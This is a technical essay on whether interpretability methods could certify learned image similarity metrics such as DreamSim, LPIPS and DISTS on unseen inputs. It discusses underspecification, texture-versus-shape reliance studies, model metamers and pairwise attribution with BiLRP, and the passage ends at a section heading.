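# Whether interpretability could certify a learned similarity metric on unseen inputs

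## Learned similarity metrics and what certifying one would require

A similarity metric is a function that takes two inputs and returns a number for how different they are. Programs use these metrics to find pictures that resemble a given one, or to measure how much compression has damaged an image. Older metrics use a hand-written formula, such as the squared difference between corresponding pixels. These formulas are easy to understand but often wrong. For example, blurring a photograph changes it a lot to the eye but only a little pixel by pixel. The usual alternative is a learned metric, a neural network that researchers train until its distances agree with human judgements on a set of examples.

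A learned metric can be checked on only a limited set of examples, so it can agree with people on every pair tested and still give bad distances on a kind of picture that nobody checked. More testing helps only with inputs that somebody thinks to collect. Researchers could instead try to use interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, to find out which properties of a picture the metric's distances depend on, and work out from that how it will behave on untested pictures. The question is whether such a conclusion could ever be as conclusive as a proof.

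### Building a learned metric

Most learned metrics begin with networks that somebody trained for another purpose. A network of this kind turns an input x into an embedding f(x), a list of numbers, and the metric is a distance between embeddings. Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023), in *DreamSim*, started from three such networks: DINO, which learned from unlabelled images; CLIP, which learned to match images with their captions; and OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. They laid the three embeddings end to end, which gives 1,792 numbers per image, and defined the distance as

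d(x, y) = 1 − cos(f(x), f(y)).

The cosine is the dot product of the two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction, which makes d 0, and it falls as the angle between them grows.

Before any tuning, this distance matched people's choices in 90.8% of test cases. To improve on that, Fu and colleagues used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 100,000 triplets, each with a reference image and two variants from the same prompt naming a single category, and asked people which variant looked more like the reference. Over ten rounds of voting, they dropped a triplet as soon as one vote disagreed with the earlier ones. This left 20,019 triplets, about a fifth, with an average of seven votes each.

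Training then teaches the metric to place the variant people chose closer to the reference than the other variant. For a reference x and variants x₀ and x₁, let d₀ and d₁ be the variants' distances from x, and suppose people chose x₁. Training minimizes the loss max(0, 0.05 − (d₀ − d₁)), which is zero when x₁ is closer by at least 0.05 and otherwise equals the shortfall. Fu and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them, in this case about 0.67% of each model's parameters. The tuned metric agreed with people on 96.16% of held-out triplets, compared with 70.7% for LPIPS, an earlier perceptual metric in wide use.

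The 96.16% applies to images like those used in training, which are synthetic, mostly show single objects, and exclude cases on which people differ. Faces appear in under 0.5% of the data because Fu and colleagues left out categories such as "man" and "baby", since the generator tended to produce malformed images of them. They describe content containing humans as out-of-domain. Tuning also reduced agreement with people on THINGS, an older dataset on similarity between object categories.

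Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Benchmark and Models for Multi-Modal Perceptual Metrics*, found a similar drop in performance when they compared a single-network version of DreamSim with CLIP, the model it was tuned from. The tuned version scored higher on DreamSim's own kind of triplet, at 95.3% against 85.1% for CLIP. It scored lower on odd-one-out puzzles, where the task is to find the image in three that does not belong (61.4% against 71.3%), and on image retrieval (38.0 against 43.8). Some of the drop may reflect a different sense of similarity rather than a worse one, because the right answers in the odd-one-out puzzles come from category labels, while the images in a DreamSim triplet share a category. Deciding whether tuning made the metric worse requires settling what it was supposed to measure.

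### The intended metric, divergence and certificates

The intended metric, d*, is the notion of similarity that the builders want, which they can judge on some pairs but cannot write down in full. It is hard to specify because images can be similar in one sense and different in another. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a red circle, which resembles a red square in colour and a blue circle in shape. For *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) collected about a million judgements in which people picked the odd one out of three images with respect to a named aspect, such as pose or lighting. Two randomly chosen annotators would agree 67.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. DreamSim's choices matched an annotator's 50.5% of the time. DreamSim returns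 the same distance whatever the aspect, so the gap probably comes more from using one number for many senses of similarity than from bad training. From here on, we assume that the builders have fixed one sense and that d* is the distance in that sense.

An off-distribution divergence is a pair of inputs (x, y), at least one of them unlike the training and test data, for which |d(x, y) − d*(x, y)| > ε, where ε is a tolerance that the builders choose. A certificate is a proof that a stated set S contains no such pair. In symbols:

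for every (x, y) in S, |d(x, y) − d*(x, y)| ≤ ε.

This assumes that d and d* share a scale, and human data do not supply one. People struggle to give image pairs consistent scores, as Wang and colleagues note, which is why researchers ask for comparisons, and comparisons fix at most the order of distances. One can restate the definition in terms of order: a divergence is then a triplet in which y is clearly closer to x than z is by d*, while z is closer by d. The version with a scale implies a version of this. If d is within ε of d* on both pairs, and d*(x, z) exceeds d*(x, y) by more than 2ε, then

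d(x, z) − d(x, y) ≥ (d*(x, z) − ε) − (d*(x, y) + ε) > 0,

and d gives the right order. A certificate would therefore guarantee correct comparisons wherever the intended gap is wide enough.

A lot depends on S. If S is the test set, checking each pair against a human judgement is a complete proof and a useless one. If S is every possible pair of images, the proof has to cover static, X-rays and styles of drawing that nobody has invented yet. The interesting sets reach past the observed data but still have a description, such as "any two photographs, with or without a watermark". (Researchers have built perceptual metrics with proofs for one narrower set, the small perturbations of a given image.)

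Even a perfect test score is weaker than a certificate. DreamSim's test set has 2,120 triplets. If a metric's true error rate on triplets from the same source were p, its chance of getting all 2,120 right would be (1 − p)²¹²⁰, which is about 5% at p = 0.14%. A perfect score would therefore make an error rate much above 0.14% implausible for synthetic pictures of single objects. It would put no useful limit on the error rate for photographs of crowds, because the source almost never produces them.

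Supporting evidence makes a divergence less likely without excluding it. Examples include a good score on a second dataset, or an experiment in which painting over the background hardly changes the distances. Such evidence can be strong enough to act on, but it leaves exceptions possible, and they matter more when something is searching for them. Training an image generator to make d small is such a search, because the training rewards any picture that d wrongly scores as close.

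### Two metrics that no observed pair can separate

Suppose each input has just two properties: a shape, which is a number, and a mark, which is 1 if the input carries it and 0 if it does not. The mark could be a watermark in the corner. The builders want shape alone to count. Here are two candidate metrics, with Δ for the difference between the two inputs:

A(x, y) = |Δshape|

B(x, y) = |Δshape| + 5|Δmark|

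If no observed input carries the mark, Δmark is 0 for every observed pair, and A and B return the same number every time. Take x with shape 2, y with shape 3 and z with shape 6, all unmarked. Both metrics give 1 for (x, y) and 4 for (x, z). Now put the mark on y. A still gives 1 for (x, y), but B gives 6, and by B the closer match to x is now z. (Mark x as well and the two metrics agree about x and y again, since only a difference in the mark counts.)

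More data of the same kind would not help, because the metric would fit the observed pairs equally well with any number c in place of the 5. Training does not determine c either. The loss depends on c only through the product c|Δmark|, which is zero for every training pair, so the gradient with respect to c is zero and c keeps its initial value unless something else in the procedure, such as a penalty on large weights, changes it. Inspection can still distinguish A from B because their weights differ, and anyone who reads the two formulas can see the difference even though no observed pair reveals it.

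Machine-learning researchers call the general situation underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes training procedures that can return many predictors with equally strong held-out scores but very different behaviour in deployment, with examples from medical imaging to genomics. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) defines underspecification by the number of ways to fit the data that lead to different predictions on other data. DreamSim's training could also be underspecified. Fu and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds and got test scores between 95.1% and 96.3%, but those scores don't show whether the five networks would agree with one another on a photograph of a crowd.

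A real mark can also appear in the training data as a spurious cue, a feature that goes with similarity there but is no part of d*. In *Deep Perceptual Similarity is Adaptable to Ambiguous Contexts*, Pihlgren, Sandin and Liwicki trained metrics to follow arbitrary rankings of six image distortions, so that, for example, a metric had to score a blurred copy as closer to the original than a rotated one. With one network design, average accuracy rose from 53% to 89% on the kind of image they trained on, and from 52% to 75% on another kind. They suspect that the metrics may have learned to recognise distortions instead of measuring similarity, but they did not test this. Rotating or shifting an image leaves gaps that the software fills with black, so a metric could do well by detecting black pixels. If they are right, such a metric would misjudge an undistorted photograph with a black border.

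LPIPS is a useful comparison because Zhang and colleagues, who introduced it, reported both how tuning changed its scores and what the tuned weights look like. The metric runs two image patches through a pretrained image classifier and compares the activations at several layers. It multiplies the difference in each channel (the output of one learned filter) by a weight, squares the results and adds them up. Zhang and colleagues tuned it on artificially distorted patches, then tested it on the output of real software for jobs such as deblurring and colouring, which the training had not included. Learning only the channel weights improved 11 of 12 scores on the real outputs. Tuning the whole network was riskier. With AlexNet, an early image classifier, it raised agreement with people from 76.8% to 80.6% on the trained kinds of distortion, where people agree with one another 82.6% of the time,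 but lowered it from 65.0% to 64.3% on the real outputs.

That loss is small, and the other two networks still scored higher than they had untuned, though lower than with the channel weights alone. This is modest evidence of danger, but someone who saw only the first pair of AlexNet numbers would have expected the second pair to rise too.

The channel weights can also be read directly, like the 5 in metric B. In the AlexNet version, about half of them are exactly zero, including 79.7% of those in the first layer. A channel with weight zero adds nothing to the sum for any pair of images, seen or unseen, which we can establish by reading the weight, without testing. But a first-layer channel also feeds the later layers, where some channels have nonzero weights, so the distance can still depend on it. The weight also doesn't show what the channel detects. To conclude from a zero weight that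 the metric ignores watermarks, one would have to show that watermarks affect the network only through that channel.

Some experiments suggest that a network's internals carry information about its behavior on unseen inputs that its scores lack. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of transformers, the design behind current language models, on simple synthetic tasks. In each task, several rules fit the familiar inputs perfectly but disagree on others, much like A and B. The researchers predicted which rule each network would follow on unfamiliar inputs using only its attention patterns on familiar ones (records of which parts of the input the network draws on). But when they disabled the patterns, they found that a pattern could suppress the rule it predicted. So a forecast could succeed without a correct account of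 what the pattern was doing, but a proof would need that account.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) first identifies the causal mechanism behind a language model's correct answers on familiar inputs, then predicts whether an answer to an unfamiliar input will be correct by checking whether the same mechanism is at work. The method needs the new input before it can predict anything, but a certificate has to cover inputs nobody has yet. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) suggests that fully understanding a model may let people predict its behaviour on unfamiliar data, but acknowledges that detecting failures of generalisation remains a significant challenge for current methods.

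### The argument for certification

In the toy case, the step from "the mark has weight zero" to "no divergence" takes a second, and it leans on a lot that the story simply stipulates. The properties have names and exact values, the formula lists all of them and applies to every input, and everyone knows that shape alone should count. Nobody gets these things for free with a real network. Spelled out, the argument that inspection could certify a learned metric has five premises:

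1. "The metric ignores this cue" has an exact meaning that somebody can check.
2. Inspection finds the features that the metric uses, where a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of its internal activity.
3. Inspection finds all of them.
4. The explanation still holds on unseen inputs.
5. The features found, and their weights, are the intended ones.

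If all five premises are true, then on every pair in S, d is a known function of known features and that function agrees with d* to within ε, so S contains no divergence. The sections below test each premise.

Finding features and finding all of them are separate premises, as metric B shows. An inspector who finds B's shape feature, describes it correctly and stops there has said nothing false about B, but her description also fits metric A. She could realistically overlook a feature, because a network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions (superposition). She may miss some features, though, provided she can prove that together they never move d on S by more than the tolerance allows.

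The premise about unseen inputs is also needed, because a network may weight features differently on inputs nobody has examined. Suppose a network computes |Δshape| + c|Δmark|, where c is 0 in daylight scenes and 5 in night scenes. An inspector who studies it only on daylight scenes, some with the mark and some without, can find both features and correctly measure c as 0. Her explanation is accurate for every scene she studied but wrong for night scenes.

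Whether the features are the intended ones depends on more than the network. In principle, a complete reading of the weights could establish everything else on the list without anyone knowing what d* is. Reading B's formula shows that a mark counts for 5, but not whether the builders wanted marks to count. DreamSim already raises this kind of question. In a test on ordinary photographs, Fu and colleagues found that its choices line up somewhat with whether people appear in the pictures, about 55% of the time where chance is 50%, although its tuning data contain almost no people. The figure for the untuned OpenCLIP network is nearly the same, so the sensitivity may well be left over from pretraining. Whether it is a fault depends on how much the presence of a person should affect similarity, and the triplets meant to teach the network d* contain little evidence about that.

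## What it means for a metric to ignore texture

The first premise says that "the metric ignores this cue" has an exact meaning that somebody can check. Texture, the surface pattern that distinguishes fur from gravel, makes a hard test case. Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about how much image networks depend on it, and a good part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things under one name. "Ignores texture" can make at least four claims:

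- Texture is unreadable: nobody can work out an image's texture from its embedding.
- Texture is inert: changing it does not move the distance.
- Texture is outranked: when texture points one way and shape the other, the output follows shape.
- Texture is dispensable: removing it costs little accuracy.

### How the four claims come apart

Suppose every image has a shape, round or square, and a texture, smooth or rough, each coded as 0 or 1. A network's embedding lists both numbers, and the distance between two images is d = |Δshape|, the absolute difference between their shape values. The texture can be read from the embedding but has no effect on the distance. Something similar could happen in DreamSim, whose distance uses the cosine between two embeddings and so depends only on their directions. If the network stored roughness only in an embedding's length, roughness would be readable but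 would not affect the distance.

A metric can also depend on texture when nobody can recover the texture from its embeddings. Suppose the embedding is a single number, 0 for a smooth ball or a rough cube and 1 for a rough ball or a smooth cube. If all four objects are equally common, an object with either embedding is equally likely to be smooth or rough, so the embedding doesn't reveal its texture. But roughening a smooth ball changes its embedding from 0 to 1, which changes its distance to every other object. So a failed attempt to read texture from an embedding doesn't show that the metric ignores texture.

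With d = 10|Δshape| + |Δtexture|, shape outweighs texture. A rough ball is at distance 1 from a smooth ball and 10 from a rough cube. Texture still affects the distance, and between two balls it alone determines which is closer. The effect of removing texture depends on the test. It changes no answers if every question is a choice between a ball and a cube, but it reduces the metric to chance if every choice is between two balls.

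Finally, let d = |Δshape| + 5|Δtexture|, and suppose that the right answer in every test question matches the reference in both shape and texture. If all the images have the same texture, the metric still gets every answer right from shape alone, so texture is dispensable. But shape does not outrank texture, because the rough ball is closer to the rough cube (distance 1) than to the smooth ball (distance 5).

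A certificate requires texture to be inert, because a divergence is defined by distances alone. Inert texture is also dispensable, and it is outranked as long as shape affects the distance at all. But texture can be dispensable or outranked without being inert, and the best-known experiments measure those two properties.

### Cue conflict and suppression

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small learned filters, rely more on shape than on texture. The networks had been trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface appearance of another, to make 1,280 images with conflicting cues, such as a cat with elephant skin. Silhouettes and edge drawings would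 have isolated shape more cleanly, but such networks classify them poorly because these pictures are so unlike the training data.

People and networks sorted these images into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used CNN. Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the style of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. For that network, the figure rose to 81%.

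Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, made three criticisms of the experiment. The transferred textures included colour and bits of outline. Style transfer also painted texture over the background, so the texture category filled more of the image than the shape category did. And people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have pushed them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues also questioned whether following a cue when cues conflict shows that a network depends on it. A network could follow the more conspicuous of two conflicting cues and still not need that cue in an ordinary photograph.

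Their own method weakens one cue at a time and measures what share of the original accuracy remains. They disrupted shape by cutting the image into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall outline (global shape), and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the parts of an object (local shape). They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail while mostly keeping strong edges. Twenty people saw the same images as the networks and this time chose from written category names. The table gives the percentage of their original accuracy that people and some of the networks kept.

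| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The basic ResNet50 lost about as much accuracy without texture as without global shape, and far more without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no inherent texture bias and that this ResNet50 relied mainly on local shape. With better training, the same architecture kept more than twice as much accuracy without local shape, so the architecture alone doesn't determine this weakness.

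Suppression reduces a cue but never fully removes it, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge, so "without texture" overstates what the filter does. At nearly the same filter setting, they found that images kept 55% of their local variance and 49% of their high-frequency energy, two stand-ins for texture. The 80% is therefore accuracy with roughly half the texture left. Shuffling also adds blocky edges, which may confuse a network whether or not it needs shape. The choice of photographs may matter too. Most were ones that a ResNet50 had classified with high confidence, and such photographs may contain several cues that would each be enough to classify them, making any single cue look dispensable.

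Burgert and colleagues also trained the same architecture on other kinds of image. On everyday photographs, shuffling did the most damage and the texture filter did little. Medical networks depended more on colour, but results varied a lot. The filter caused moderate losses on tissue and blood-cell images and had little effect on retinas and skin. In remote sensing (aerial and satellite images), the filter lowered accuracy substantially on all five datasets. They suggest that this is because categories such as fields and residential areas look like textures themselves. Whether a network needs texture can therefore depend on the images it was trained on, even when the architecture is the same.

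### Two replies from 2026

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to the cue-conflict score because it is a ratio. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The shape score can therefore rise just because texture recognition has got worse. This probably happened when the team stored ResNets' numbers at lower and lower precision. The cue-conflict score rose, suggesting a growing preference for shape, but on the team's own test the networks became less sensitive to both shape and texture.

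That test shows shape and texture in separate images, using categories that people recognise easily, and measures how highly the network ranks the correct label among all its labels. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. This supports Burgert and colleagues' main conclusion. But Kim and colleagues also say that the suppression experiments do not fully account for low-level texture cues, and that completely isolating texture from leftover shape is an open problem.

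Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, keep the suppression method and reach the opposite conclusion. Their objection is that a texture filter and a shape distortion may destroy different amounts of information about the category. If so, a bigger loss of accuracy may reflect a harsher alteration and not a stronger dependence. To put alterations on one scale, they describe each image with fixed, hand-designed measurements and compute J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an alteration is then

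damage = 1 − J(altered images) / J(clean images).

In a comparison of blurring, which suppresses texture, and smooth warping, which disrupts shape, all five CNNs kept less accuracy under blur at similar levels of damage. This suggests that they depend more on texture than on shape.

Jiang and colleagues changed the two alterations and the scale, so this isn't a direct replication. Blur also harms shape. In their measurements, a representative blur kept 79% of one edge-based score and only 57% of another, so some of the lost accuracy may come from weakened outlines. The damage scale also depends on which hand-designed measurements it includes. They present the result as conditional on the alterations, models, dataset and measurements they used, which seems right.

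These results conflict less than the titles suggest. Cue-conflict experiments measure which cue a model follows when shape and texture disagree, while suppression experiments measure how well it does when a cue is removed, and each suppression experiment removed something slightly different. The researchers also define texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues count any region with the same statistics throughout, so a wall of bottles is a texture even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues include fine surface detail and rapid local variation. Until somebody finds an operation that changes only texture, a ResNet-50's "reliance on texture" has no single value to measure.

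### Measuring texture sensitivity in a metric

All of these experiments test classifiers. A metric returns no label that could be wrong, but the idea carries over: change the texture of one image in a pair and measure how far the distance moves. If T is the alteration, say replacing a patch of grass with different grass, the movement is

|d(T(x), y) − d(x, y)|.

Only one image should change, because altering both can cancel the effect, as it did when both inputs carried the mark in metric B.

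A single measurement can cover many pairs if the distance obeys the triangle inequality, which says that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Replacing x with T(x) then changes the distance to any y by at most d(x, T(x)). DreamSim's distance, 1 − cos, breaks this rule, but its square root obeys it because it is proportional to the straight-line distance between embeddings scaled to length 1. Suppose the altered image is at distance 0.01 from the original (square root 0.1). For any y at distance 0.25 from the original (square root 0.5), the square root for the altered image must lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so the new distance lies between 0.16 and 0.36. This holds even for an unseen y, so it is a certificate, but only for one x and one alteration. It is also loose, since a distance of only 0.01 permits a shift of up to 0.11.

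Perceptual metrics have difficulty recognising that two samples of the same texture look alike. In *Image Quality Assessment*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) compared a photograph of grass with a heavily compressed copy and with a new sample of the same grass. People rated the new sample as the better match. LPIPS and several older metrics gave the compressed copy a better score, because they compare images point by point and the blades in the new sample don't line up with those in the original.

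Ding and colleagues built a metric, DISTS, to tolerate this kind of resampling. It runs both images through the filters of a pretrained classifier and compares each filter's outputs using two terms. The texture term compares their averages over the whole image, which rearranging the grass hardly changes. The structure term measures how well they correlate position by position. Training adjusts only the weights on these terms, to match human ratings of image quality and to shrink the distance between patches cut from the same texture.

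To test it, they made 15 versions of each of ten textures, including distorted copies, synthetic imitations and fresh crops, and asked ten people to rank the versions by similarity to the original. Although the sample was small, DISTS matched the people's rankings far more closely than the other metrics did, with a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.39 for LPIPS and 0.31 for SSIM, a standard hand-written formula.

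DISTS is still sensitive to differences between textures. When Ding and colleagues used its distances to match photographs of 250 textured surfaces to labelled examples, it identified 92.6% correctly, which would be impossible if texture had no effect on the distances. The distance changes little when one patch of grass replaces another, and more when gravel replaces the grass. DISTS was designed to tolerate the first kind of change, called resampling, but a claim that resampling has no effect would be false. It usually changes the distance a little, because Ding and colleagues included the raw pixels in the comparison, with a minimum weight, so that only identical images have a distance of zero.

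Many users want a metric to respond to texture. Zhao and Simoncelli (2026), in *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion*, use DreamSim to score how closely generated textures resemble photographed ones, which makes sense only if its distance depends on texture. Wang and colleagues let the user choose: with two pictures of horses, a prompt can ask about the animals' pose or about the texture and colour of the ground. (Who gets to decide which cues should count is a separate problem.)

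*Foundation Models Boost Low-Level Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2024) runs a test that alters only one image, though it changes geometry rather than texture. It shifts, enlarges or rotates the distorted image very slightly, leaves the reference alone, and checks whether a metric's scores still agree with human ones. After a 1% sideways shift, DISTS's rank correlation with human scores fell only from 0.58 to 0.56. For PSNR, a formula based on squared pixel differences, it fell from 0.41 to −0.08. But a steady correlation is weaker evidence than a steady distance. If the shift added 0.2 to every distance, the correlation would not change, but the metric could still misjudge a comparison between a shifted picture and an unshifted one.

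### Metrics that ignore too much

A metric that returned 0 for every pair would ignore texture completely, but it would be useless because it would ignore every other difference too. Milder versions of this fault occur in practice. *DiffSim* (2024) reports that the embeddings of CLIP and DINO emphasise an image's category over its detailed appearance, which sometimes conflicts with human perception.

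In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) generated model metamers, which are inputs that produce nearly the same activity in a network as some natural input does. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the activity at a chosen layer matched the activity for a photograph. Every later layer then matches too, because all its input comes through that layer. When people tried to sort the resulting images into 16 categories, they did little better than guessing on metamers made at late layers, and many of these images looked like noise. The networks still assigned them to the photograph's category.

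The same thing happened with networks that learn embeddings without labels, so the fault does not come from training on categories. If a metric compares only embeddings, an image that matches a photograph's embedding is at a distance of almost zero from the photograph, even if people see only static. An optimiser that minimises d could find such an image.

Feather and colleagues also made metamers from networks trained on the repainted ImageNet. This training had raised ResNet-50's shape share in cue conflicts to 81%, but it had no measurable effect on how hard the metamers were for people to recognise. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to cause mistakes, made the metamers easier to recognise, but those from late layers were still harder to recognise than natural images.

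Much of what each network ignores seems to be specific to that network, since people tended to fail to recognise the same metamers that other networks failed to recognise. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) matches activity in several CNNs at once and reports that the resulting images can be recognisable. DreamSim might benefit in the same way, because an image has to match three embeddings to be at zero distance. However, its three networks are vision transformers, so the result may not apply to them.

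Ding and colleagues ran a similar search on metrics themselves, starting from noise and lowering the distance to a reference photograph. With DISTS, the search recovered the photograph. With LPIPS, it recovered most of the detail but left visible artefacts. It failed badly with GTI-CNN, even though the distance had fallen a long way. GTI-CNN discards information to tolerate small geometric changes, and this also made it insensitive to other changes. DISTS does better here partly because it keeps the pixels, but it guarantees only that two different pictures never have a distance of exactly zero, so two very different pictures could still have a very small one.

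Such searches can show that a metric ignores too much, but a search that finds nothing doesn't rule this out, because it may have used the wrong method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a gradient-free search that finds images a network treats as equivalent, much farther from the reference than metamers are. Metamers had therefore revealed only part of what those networks ignore.

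### What a precise claim must name

A checkable version of "the metric ignores texture" names a set of transformations, a tolerance τ and a set of inputs S. It says that for every x and y in S and every transformation T in the set,

|d(T(x), y) − d(x, y)| ≤ τ.

The transformations determine whether the claim covers new grass or gravel, and the inputs determine whether it covers farmland. The claim needs a tolerance because even DISTS's score changes slightly. In this form the first premise holds, although the claim is now about particular operations rather than "texture". It also needs a second claim that sets a minimum change in score for differences that should count, because otherwise a metric that always returns 0 would pass.

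The claim then has a definite use in the argument for certification. Suppose that d is within e of d* on the original pair, and that the intended distance itself moves by at most η when T alters x. The errors add up at worst, so

|d(T(x), y) − d*(T(x), y)| ≤ e + τ + η.

If the sum is no more than ε, the altered pair cannot be a divergence, even if nobody has looked at it. A judgement that was good for one photograph then extends to all its permitted alterations. Attribution and other inspection methods might help establish τ, which depends only on the network. The builders have to supply η, which depends on how much they think the alteration should matter.

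## What inspecting similarity models has found

The second premise is that inspection finds the features a metric uses. Researchers designed most attribution methods to divide a classifier's score for one label among the pixels of one picture. A metric's score depends on two pictures, and a watermark in one may matter only because the other has one too. An attribution for a metric therefore has to work with pairs of features, one from each picture.

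### Dividing a score among pairs of features

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, introduced a method for this called BiLRP. It applies to models that score similarity with a dot product of embeddings,

s(x, y) = Σₖ fₖ(x) fₖ(y),

where fₖ(x) is the k-th number in the embedding of x. If every number in both embeddings is a sum of contributions from input features, then multiplying out the brackets turns the score into a sum over pairs of features.

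A linear embedding shows how this works. Give each input a shape and a mark, as before, and let f₁ = shape + mark and f₂ = 2 × mark. Take x with shape 2 and y with shape 3, both carrying the mark. Their embeddings are (3, 2) and (4, 2), so the score is 3 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 16. The first product expands to (2 + 1)(3 + 1) = 6 + 2 + 3 + 1, and the second, which comes entirely from the marks, is 4. Adding up the terms for each pair of features gives this table:

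| | Shape of y | Mark of y |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of x | 6 | 2 |
| Mark of x | 3 | 5 |

The table's entries sum to 16, and those involving the mark account for 10 of that. If we erase both marks, the embeddings become (2, 0) and (3, 0) and the score falls to 6, as the table predicts. But for an unmarked pair, every entry involving the mark is zero, so an inspector who looked only at tables for unmarked pairs would learn nothing about the mark, however many she studied.

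In a deep network, the embedding isn't a simple sum over pixels, so BiLRP has to construct one. It borrows a method for classifiers called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the value of one output neuron and divides it among the neurons in the layer below, then divides their shares among the layer below that, and so on down to the pixels. If neuron j has activation aⱼ and feeds neuron k with weight wⱼₖ, its share of k's value is

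aⱼρ(wⱼₖ) / Σⱼ aⱼρ(wⱼₖ), where ρ(w) = w + γ max(0, w).

The setting γ, which is zero or more, gives extra emphasis to positive weights. Running LRP once for each number in each embedding and then combining the results gives

BiLRP(x, y) = Σₖ LRP(fₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(fₖ(y)).

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry in the first list by every entry in the second, which produces a table like the one above for each k.

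Eberle and colleagues prove that the entries sum exactly to the score in networks whose units pass on positive values, turn negative ones into zero and add no constant offsets. This doesn't settle which pixels should get credit, because different values of γ can divide the same total differently. To choose a value, they trained a network to copy a hand-coded similarity rule, for which they knew the right explanation, and found that values above zero worked better. The table for a deep network is therefore a well-motivated way to divide the score, but it doesn't necessarily predict how erasing a mark would change that score.

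The table is also too big to read. Two images of 224 × 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion pairs of pixels, so researchers usually group the pixels into patches and draw only the larger entries. The many small entries they omit could still add up to a significant total. For DreamSim's cosine similarity, one could divide every entry by the lengths of the two embeddings, but those lengths also depend on the pixels, and the table would not show how.

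### Similar for the wrong reasons

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, used BiLRP to look for images that a model correctly scores as similar, but for a bad reason. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people around it. The figures below are from the 2024 preprint. *Nature Machine Intelligence* has published the study, according to BIFOLD, a Berlin institute where several of the researchers work.

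They began with PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP tuned on medical images and their captions. For pairs of chest X-rays from COVID patients, BiLRP traced much of the similarity to text printed on both images. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on PubMedCLIP's embeddings to detect COVID. The X-rays came from a large US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection that predates the pandemic and a smaller, more varied collection on GitHub.

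The classifier's balanced accuracy, which gives positive and negative cases equal weight, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH test image correctly but wrongly flagged 40% of the COVID-negative images from GitHub. That is 10 of only 25 images, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 23% to 59%. Even 23% would be bad for a diagnostic tool, and the overall accuracy does not reveal the problem.

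Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the classifier's mistakes to text printed on the images. In the NIH images, the text tends to sit in the upper right corner, where the classifier treats it as evidence against COVID. The negative images from GitHub have different markings. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a set of heatmaps. Erasing the text and counting the mistakes again would be a stronger test.

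BiLRP had shown CLIP matching photographs of two garbage trucks by a logo in the corner of both. The researchers then trained a classifier on CLIP's embeddings to tell eight kinds of truck apart, and pasted a similar logo onto every test image. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, and 55.1% of the remaining errors were other trucks labelled as garbage trucks. Of two other models trained without labels, SimCLR lost 0.3 points and BarlowTwins lost none. This fits the BiLRP tables, where both had matched the trucks themselves.

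On photographs of fish, BiLRP showed all three models responding to the people holding the fish and hardly at all to the fish. CLIP responded to faces, while SimCLR and BarlowTwins responded to bodies. The accuracy figures are less clear evidence of this reliance on people. When images containing people were reweighted so that the people no longer indicated the species, SimCLR's accuracy on them fell from 82.2% to 78.6% and BarlowTwins' from 83.1% to 75.6%. But SimCLR scored only 78.4% on images without people, so people can't fully explain its lower accuracy. BarlowTwins scored 81.1% without people, so its drop is stronger evidence. For both models, more than 70% of the errors on images with people were guesses of one of the six fish that people most often hold in the original data, compared with 55.4% for an ordinary supervised classifier.

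Kauffmann and colleagues suspect that the training methods are largely responsible. Printed text helps CLIP match images with captions. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn to recognise when two crops come from the same photograph, and a person in the middle is often enough to match them. If they are right, a metric built on one of these networks may inherit features that nobody chose for judging similarity. DreamSim contains CLIP and OpenCLIP, but in a different architecture from the CLIP tested here, so it would need a separate test to show whether it also matches pictures by their logos.

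### Removing what inspection found

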